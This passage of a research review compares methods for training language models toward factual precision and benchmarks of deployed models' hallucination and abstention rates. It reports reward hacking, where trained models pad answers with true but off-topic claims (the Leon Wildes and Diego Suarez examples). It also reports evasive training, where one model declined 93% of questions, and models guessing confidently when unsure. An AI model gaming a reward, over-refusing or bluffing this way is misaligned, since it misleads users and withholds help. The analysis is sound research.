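FLAME avoids teaching the model new facts during instruction tuning. A model first sorts the instructions into those that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. FLAME keeps the human answers to the non-factual instructions. For the factual ones, the base model writes the answers, with five similar instructions and their human answers in the prompt as examples.

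In the DPO stage, the team scores the tuned model's answers for instruction following and for factual precision, and builds separate preference pairs from each score. The team discards factuality pairs whose two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction, so that the model doesn't learn to be accurate by being unhelpful.

On Llama-2-70B, FLAME reached a biography precision of 47.9%, compared with 42.3% for standard tuning followed by standard DPO. It also won 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons with that standard model, which suggests that it became more accurate without becoming less helpful. But the factuality score does not reward detail, and Lin and colleagues found that their models sometimes gave less detailed answers about unfamiliar subjects.

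### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, scored new answers throughout training, whereas FLAME's preference pairs stay fixed while the model changes. Their method, called FactGRPO in the reproduction, has the model write its reasoning before its answer. The method samples four responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Scoring during training requires a fast checker, so the team ran VeriScore's steps in parallel, cutting the checking time per response from about two minutes to under five seconds.

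With S supported claims out of T, the reward is

R = S/(1 + T) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J.

J is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer over one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is close to precision, which a model can raise by making only a few safe claims. The second rewards supported claims, with a smaller bonus for each additional one. The third is meant to stop a model from collecting supported claims by changing the subject. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

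Applied to the two hypothetical answers from the opening section, and leaving out relevance, the reward gives these scores with natural logarithms:

| | Answer A (9 of 10 claims true) | Answer B (24 of 30 claims true) |
|---|---|---|
| S/(1 + T) | 0.818 | 0.774 |
| log(1 + S) | 2.303 | 3.219 |
| First two terms, λ = 0.01 | 0.841 | 0.806 |
| First two terms, λ = 0.1 | 1.048 | 1.096 |

B scores higher than A once λ exceeds about 0.05. The team tried weights of 0.01, which favors A, and 0.1, which favors B. Neither weight encourages wild guessing. At λ = 0.1, adding a claim to answer A raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than about a 73% chance of being true. For F1@20, the threshold was 30%.

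The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned, with different weights. The table gives averages over six test sets. For the win rate, GPT-4o judged the trained models against the model before this training.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
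| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The paper's main result, 23.1 points more precision and 23% more detail, comes from the version with λ set to zero. Detail could still rise because the first term gives slightly higher scores to longer answers of equal precision. An answer with 27 true claims out of 30 scores 0.871 on this term, compared with 0.818 for one with 9 out of 10.

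With λ at 0.01 and no relevance term, the model had the best precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it was padding its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap between what a reward measures and what its designers want.

The study has no human evaluation and used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final scores. The team ran VeriScore with different models in training and evaluation, which reduces the risk that the trained model merely learned one checker's quirks.

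### Rewards that make short answers pay

A model can exploit such a reward by padding its answers or by saying very little. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave long answers 1 point if every claim had support and 0 otherwise. To discourage thin answers, they subtracted 0.2 from an answer with no extra detail, 0.1 from one with some, and nothing from one rich in detail.

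A penalty of 0.2 for bare answers is too small to keep answers detailed when any false claim reduces the reward from 1 to 0. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. A bare answer with one claim scores 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 on average. A detailed answer with ten claims has only about a 60% chance of containing no errors, so it averages 0.60. Under these assumptions, a detailed answer scores higher on average than the bare one only if it makes five claims or fewer.

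The team trained two small models and tested each on 100 biographies and 100 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that require long factual answers. The first two columns of results are published figures, and the other two are derived from them.

| Model and test | Precision (%) | Claims per answer | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 28.7 → 75.7 | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
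| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.1 → 27.2 | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 89.9 → 97.3 | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 84.7 → 91.2 | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

Wang and colleagues call the result an evasive strategy. That description fits the LongFact results, where training removed six true claims per answer from Qwen's output along with about two false ones. The same training was much more useful on biographies, where it removed most of Qwen's false claims and slightly increased the number of true ones, even though Qwen declined to answer about 30% of the prompts.

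The team tried two ways to restore detail. In the first, the model received a point when an AI judge, told to ignore accuracy, found its answer more informative than the original model's. The number of claims barely rose, perhaps because the judge still chose the shorter, more accurate answers. In the second, the reward increased as the model's claim count got closer to the original model's. The model wrote more, but had the lowest accuracy of the versions compared on all three long-answer tests, as expected when false claims count as much as true ones. FactGRPO's detail term, by contrast, counts only supported claims.

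### A checklist of facts the model can recall

A researcher can also reward a model for covering particular facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do this with facts the base model has already shown it can state. Their method, KLCF, prepares a checklist for each training question:

1. The base model answers the question eight times.
2. Another model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
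3. A checker compares each claim with Wikipedia.
4. The team keeps the supported claims and removes duplicates and unimportant details.

During training, a model marks each item on the list as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The recall reward is the fraction of all items that are consistent with the answer, and the precision reward is the same fraction counting only the items the answer addresses. If an answer is consistent with six of ten items, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 6/7, or about 0.86.

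The checklist can't catch false claims about anything that isn't on it, so a third reward averages the output of a small model trained to predict, without searching, whether a claim is true. If the question is about a lawyer's life, the recall reward gives no credit for true statements about immigration law. A simple count of supported claims would include those statements, and they can still raise the third reward.

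The weights in the table are for recall, precision and predicted truth, in that order. The model is Qwen2.5-14B, and LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles.

| Weights | Biography precision (%) | LongWiki recall at K = 32 (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8 | 66.1 | 43.5 | |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8 | 67.8 | 42.4 | 95.0 |
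| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 94.6 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5 | 43.4 | 67.9 | 49.2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6 | 36.9 | 72.4 | 36.8 |

The model improved on every measure with the team's preferred weights (third row). The last two rows show that a trade-off remains, because putting more weight on truth raises precision further but lowers recall sharply. The high win rates are less impressive than they look because the model was compared against a raw base model with ten examples in its prompt, which ordinary instruction tuning might also have beaten easily.

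The team's test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is fairer because that model was already an assistant. KLCF raised the model's recall on LongWiki from 54.8% to 70.8% and its precision from 54.8% to 58.0%. Most of the gain was in recall, so the model had probably been leaving out many facts it could state correctly.

### Correcting preference data

The methods so far score new answers, whereas *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) corrects existing preference data. A rater may prefer a confident statement that Australia's capital is Sydney to the single word "Canberra", and standard DPO would then train the model towards the error. The paper's method, F-DPO, labels each answer as factual or not and reverses the preference if the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true.

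It also puts extra weight on pairs that differ in factuality. Standard DPO uses the margin

m = log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log[π₀(y_w)/π₀(y_l)],

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original model. F-DPO's loss for a pair is

−log σ(β(m − λ · Δh)),

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how sharply the loss responds to the margin. Δh is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual, and 0 if both answers have the same label. With λ at 100, training keeps pushing the model towards the factual answer long after standard DPO would have eased off.

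The team trained seven assistants on 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and an answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. The arrows show the change from the original model to F-DPO.

| Model | Hallucinations, held-out prompts (%) | Same, standard DPO (%) | Hallucinations, AlpacaEval (%) | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 → 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 8.50 → 8.50 |
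| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 → 8.4 | 30.2 | 1.7 → 3.0 | 8.21 → 8.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 → 8.2 | 23.8 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 8.54 → 8.55 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 → 15.4 | 29.0 | 2.0 → 2.1 | 8.40 → 8.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 → 30.0 | 40.0 | 11.0 → 9.0 | 7.30 → 7.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 → 6.8 | 9.2 | 2.3 → 1.1 | 8.10 → 8.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 → 11.6 | 14.2 | 4.4 → 4.5 | 8.10 → 8.14 |

On the held-out prompts, standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models, while F-DPO lowered it for six. Helpfulness rose for all seven on those prompts. On AlpacaEval it fell only for Qwen3-8B, an exception that Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge.

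The improvement in factuality hardly carried over to AlpacaEval. The original rates there were mostly very low, which left little room to improve, but Qwen3-8B, which had the largest gain on the held-out prompts, got slightly worse. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also labelled the training data, so the trained models may partly have learned to satisfy it. Its labelling instructions count vague or incomplete answers as false, which rewards completeness as well as truth and could help explain why helpfulness rose. Because the judge rated whole answers, the scores can't show how many true and false claims the models made.

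### Rebuilding five methods

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods in their original settings: FLAME, FactGRPO, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. They could not fully reproduce any of them. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable and trains on those labels. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning on short questions and give credit for declining to answer. FAITH also estimates whether the model knows the answer and writes that estimate into the prompt.

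For FLAME, the team retrained all four versions of the 70-billion-parameter model. The win rates are against standard tuning followed by standard DPO.

| Training | Biography precision, published (%) | Biography precision, reproduced (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning | 44.7 | 53.9 | 26.1 |
| Standard tuning, then DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0 |
| FLAME tuning | 49.5 | 54.6 | 19.3 |
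| FLAME tuning, then FLAME's DPO | 47.9 | 54.2 | 37.7 |

The reproduced precision is 5 to 9 points higher in every row, so the differences within each column are more informative than the levels. FLAME still beat the standard pipeline, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. In both columns, every DPO stage lowered precision, and FLAME's version lowered it less. The claim about helpfulness did not hold, since the full method won 37.7% of comparisons instead of the published 51.2%. The original reward models are not public and the original judge is no longer available, so the team used substitutes. With one training run, they can't tell how much of the gap these substitutions caused.

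FactAlign had the most encouraging results for improving accuracy and detail together. On 190 prompts, the released version made 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones than its base model, which raised precision from 67.5% to 73.0%. The gain also held with Wikipedia as the source of evidence. But when the team retrained FactAlign on a smaller model, without the general preference data the developers had mixed in, its F1@100 fell by 2.6 points.

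KnowRL's published gain reproduced, but the model also answered far fewer questions, which undermines the gain. The reward is +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is 3p − 1, so declining has a higher average reward when p is below two-thirds. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy among attempted answers rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but refusals rose from 10% to 93% and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

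FAITH had the opposite problem. It never declined to answer in three of its four test sets and almost never in the fourth. Its tuning data consist of very short answers, and when the team applied the method to a model whose biographies had averaged 274 words, the biographies shrank to three words.

The attempt to reproduce FactGRPO is the least conclusive. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and supported claims per answer fell by about one, while on the factual instructions from AlpacaEval precision rose by 2.8 points and supported claims fell by about two. But the team trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained only small LoRA adapters instead of the whole model, as the original did, so the results are weak evidence of how the full procedure would perform.

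### The same model and the same tests

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on common tests. The table covers 490 biographies. In the last two columns, a claim earns credit only if it is supported and a language model also judged it relevant to the prompt.

| Training | Claims | Supported claims | Precision (%) | Precision, relevant only (%) | F1@20, relevant only |
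|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 0.036 |

Only two results were significantly better than no training, and neither was much of an improvement. FAITH's precision on relevant claims rose because its answers were only a few words long and contained less than one claim on average. FactGRPO's F1@20 rose by 0.017, but the gain is not significant if K is 23 instead of 20. On the AlpacaEval instructions, no method had a significant advantage.

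No method significantly improved results on the two short-answer tests, either. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH. FLAME was right more often on the SimpleQA questions it attempted, but it attempted fewer, and its overall share of correct answers barely changed.

Using fixed preference data or new answers scored during training made little difference. For the four methods with their own supervised stage, later training changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. The team suspects that supervised tuning had already set the format and length of the answers, leaving the later stage little to change.

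### True claims that don't answer the question

For every model that wrote long answers, counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the AlpacaEval instructions. These drops are upper limits, because the relevance filter also removed many useful details. In the team's audit of 300 claims, two annotators confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels, counting only the claims on which they agreed.

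In one off-topic answer, a FactGRPO model asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. If the model had only admitted that it didn't know, it would have made no claims and scored zero on that term. Even with the relevance term included, the admission could have earned at most 0.1. A reward that counts supported claims therefore strongly encourages a model to write about something else when it has no information about the subject.

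Amatya and colleagues describe adding irrelevant true claims as reward hacking, and found that the reward rose with the number of these claims. The evidence that training made them more common is weaker. Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for models that wrote long answers. The original experiment is better evidence of harm, because the win rate fell below 50% when the reward lacked a relevance term.

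Other scoring choices had even larger effects than the relevance filter. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking, placing FactGRPO significantly above the untrained model. Changing K moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. VeriScore's errors also leaned toward rejecting true claims. Where both annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Because the results depend so much on how answers are scored, the evaluation could easily miss a real but modest improvement.

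### What the common test leaves open

In the common test, the team ran each method once, on one 8-billion-parameter model, with small adapters and usually less training than the original papers used. Results might be better with larger models or full training.

The starting model also matters. FLAME compared its method with standard tuning on a base model, whereas the common test measures whether each method can improve an assistant that Meta had already tuned extensively. A method could work better than standard tuning on a base model and still not improve an already tuned assistant.

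The test of FLAME also departs from the method's central idea, which is to train a model on its own answers because another model's answers may contain facts it doesn't know. The team instead trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human answers and reused tuning answers written by Llama-2-70B. The lack of a gain is therefore weak evidence against training a model on its own answers.

KLCF and F-DPO were not among the five methods. KLCF's developers report a large gain in recall and a smaller gain in precision, even for a model already trained as an assistant, so it is a good candidate for the same kind of replication. A useful replication would report the number of supported and unsupported claims, the share of prompts refused and the relevance of the remaining content, because the five methods changed all of these without reliably improving answers.

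## What deployed models show

Companies that sell language models publish error rates for them, as do independent testers. The most useful reports count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a new model can make fewer errors either by answering more questions correctly or by abstaining more often.

### More claims, true and false

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that work through a problem at length before they answer. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2025) compared them with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The "neither" columns below show what remains after subtracting the two published rates from 100%, assuming that both rates are shares of all questions. OpenAI doesn't state this outright, but o1's rates on PersonQA sum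 to only 63%, which would be odd if they covered only attempted answers.

| Model | PersonQA, correct (%) | PersonQA, wrong (%) | PersonQA, neither (%) | SimpleQA, correct (%) | SimpleQA, wrong (%) | SimpleQA, neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 20 | 79 | 1 |

According to OpenAI, o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more false ones. This fits the PersonQA results, where o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1 per 100 questions. About 64% of the answers o3 gave were correct, compared with about 75% for o1. OpenAI considers the effect minor on SimpleQA, although o3 gave only two more correct answers than o1 per 100 questions there, and seven more wrong ones. It says the cause needs more research.

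The smaller o4-mini answered fewer PersonQA questions correctly than o1 but attempted more of them, so a model with less knowledge does not necessarily attempt fewer questions. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more.

### Why guessing can pay

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace false answers to both pretraining and the way developers test models. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI.

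Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This would happen even if the text contained no errors, so some false claims originate before instruction tuning begins.

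Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests don't reward it for doing so. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

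Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 and should abstain.

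The arithmetic is sound, but it describes the best strategy for getting a high test score. How well it explains the behavior of deployed models depends on how strongly developers train towards these benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues support that link with their survey and a comparison to students who bluff in exams, not with an experiment that changes the scoring and retrains a model. Raters who miss confident errors could also teach a model to guess, even without benchmarks.

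Kang and colleagues' experiments and the reproduction of KnowRL partly support the argument, since the rewards changed how often the models abstained. But a model still has to identify which answers are likely to be wrong. In one of Kalai and colleagues' own examples, DeepSeek-V3 could decline to give Kalai's birthday, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues also respond to the objection that search will solve the problem. A test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive, and search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting letters. They concede that their framework is less suited to long answers. It counts a biography with one false claim as an error, just like a biography with ten, so it can't describe a trade-off between detail and precision.

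### A test that subtracts wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs it. A language model generated the test's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. They cover six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and models must answer them from memory, without search. One question, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), is when the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Models are told in the prompt to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong.

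The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when the model's confidence is above 50%. However, the prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty.

The test's "hallucination rate" measures how a model responds when it lacks the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including abstentions and partly correct answers. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 57% correct and a net score of 20. GPT-5.5 therefore got 37% of the questions wrong and abstained or gave partly correct answers on the other 6%, so its hallucination rate was 37/43, or 86%. A model that knows little can still have a low rate. In September 2026, the lowest rate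 in Artificial Analysis' list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate models, but Anthropic's Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, mainly because of its accuracy. Only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

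### Whether newer models know more or decline more

The next table shows how the strongest models have changed since then. The columns for wrong answers, neither and precision are calculated from the published scores. "Neither" includes partly correct answers and abstentions, and precision is the number of correct answers as a share of all correct and wrong answers. Version 1.1 of the test, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

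| Model | Test version | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56 | 40 | 4 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76 |
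| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93 |

In figures from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro got about as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro but nearly halved the number it got wrong. The difference is almost entirely that the newer model declines to answer more often. Google evidently found a way to make the model withhold mostly answers that would have been wrong. This shows that a model can become much more precise without losing correct answers, at least on short questions.

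Anthropic's models improved mainly in knowledge. In Artificial Analysis's August 2026 listing, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were both more accurate than GPT-5.5 and made far fewer errors. Fable 5.1 then answered slightly more questions than Fable 5. Its correct and incorrect answers each rose by two points, so its net score stayed at 43. Anthropic describes the same shift in Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions answered from memory. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score fell slightly. OpenAI had reported a larger shift of the same kind for o3 over a year earlier.

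Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, seems to have improved in both ways. Its net score on version 1.1 was 48, compared with 37 for Opus 5 on the easier version. It was correct on 66% of questions in its second-highest setting and no more than that in its highest, so at most about 18% of its answers in the highest setting were wrong. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 on version 1 and was correct on no more than 65% of questions, so at most about 21% of its answers were wrong. That is much lower than GPT-5.5's 37%, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from knowing more and how much from declining to answer.

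As of early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Carbon scored higher because it was rarely wrong. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but it ranked below the top three in net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

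Which model is better depends on the penalty for errors. Fable 5.1 leads Carbon 68 to 59 when there is no penalty. If each error loses 3 points, the penalty for a threshold of t = 0.75, Fable 5.1's score falls to about 2 and Carbon's only to about 45. Fable 5.1 might do better than this if its prompt included the penalty, because it could then decline to answer more often. This is why Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to include the threshold.

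Other tests confirm that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on about 3%. Some models abstained often enough to limit their usefulness. GPT-oss-20B abstained on 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on about half.

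Answers in which a model abstains can still contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist and examined 64 answers in which the model abstained. In 23 of them, the model also made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 contained false information. A test that counts these answers only as abstentions would miss the errors.

Models with more knowledge still sometimes guess instead of expressing doubt. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly without search and expressed doubt on 12.9%. It gave wrong answers to the remaining 27%, about twice as many as it expressed doubt on. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

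### Longer answers and search

The tests above concern short answers from memory, but ChatGPT users often get several paragraphs from a model that can search the web. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it published a more relevant count, of the claims in answers to real ChatGPT requests with browsing switched on. The last column is an estimate from the other two, assuming that every claim was either correct or incorrect.

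| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, main | 9.6 | 5.9 | 0.6 |

Both GPT-5 models made fewer correct claims than the models they replaced, but incorrect claims fell proportionally much more. The thinking model made about 6% fewer correct claims than o3 and roughly 70% fewer incorrect ones. The main model made about 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o and about 38% fewer incorrect ones. Developers can therefore raise a deployed system's precision with a modest loss of detail, although the chart doesn't show whether the missing correct claims mattered to users. Because browsing was on, the chart also can't show how much of the gain came from better memory and how much from better use of search.

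OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination test that uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often a model's response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither measure counts correct claims or abstentions, so Astra could have improved partly by giving less information. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors and don't represent normal use.

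Astra's results on medical questions suggest that its performance doesn't depend on writing longer answers. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers can score higher on HealthBench Professional, a test for clinical uses, without being more useful, so it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Even before this deduction, Astra scored 68.2 with answers averaging 3,185 characters, while GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 with 3,818. However, the test grades answers against a list of criteria, so its scores don't measure factual precision.

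OpenAI's headline hallucination rate for Astra warrants more caution. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of the launch announcement. OpenAI first reported rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then changed them to 2% and 9.4%, and then restored the original figures. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's in every version of the announcement, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, objected that the system card gives barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

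### Too many differences between products

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of instruction tuning. o3 and o1 may differ in size, pretraining data, reinforcement learning and how much they reason before answering, and so may Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4 might have led on accuracy because of its size, reportedly 3 trillion parameters. Some scores may also combine answers from more than one model, since Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

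The short tests also miss most of the effects that instruction tuning might have on a full answer. Models taking AA-Omniscience are told not to explain their answers, so they have no opportunity to add doubtful details. OpenAI's GPT-5 chart covers full answers, but it compares finished products, so it doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

A direct test would start from one base model, tune some copies on fuller answers and others on briefer ones, and then give all the copies the same later training. It would count the true claims, false claims and abstentions in each copy's answers, with and without search. For the commercial models in these tests, only the developers could run it, because only they have the base models.
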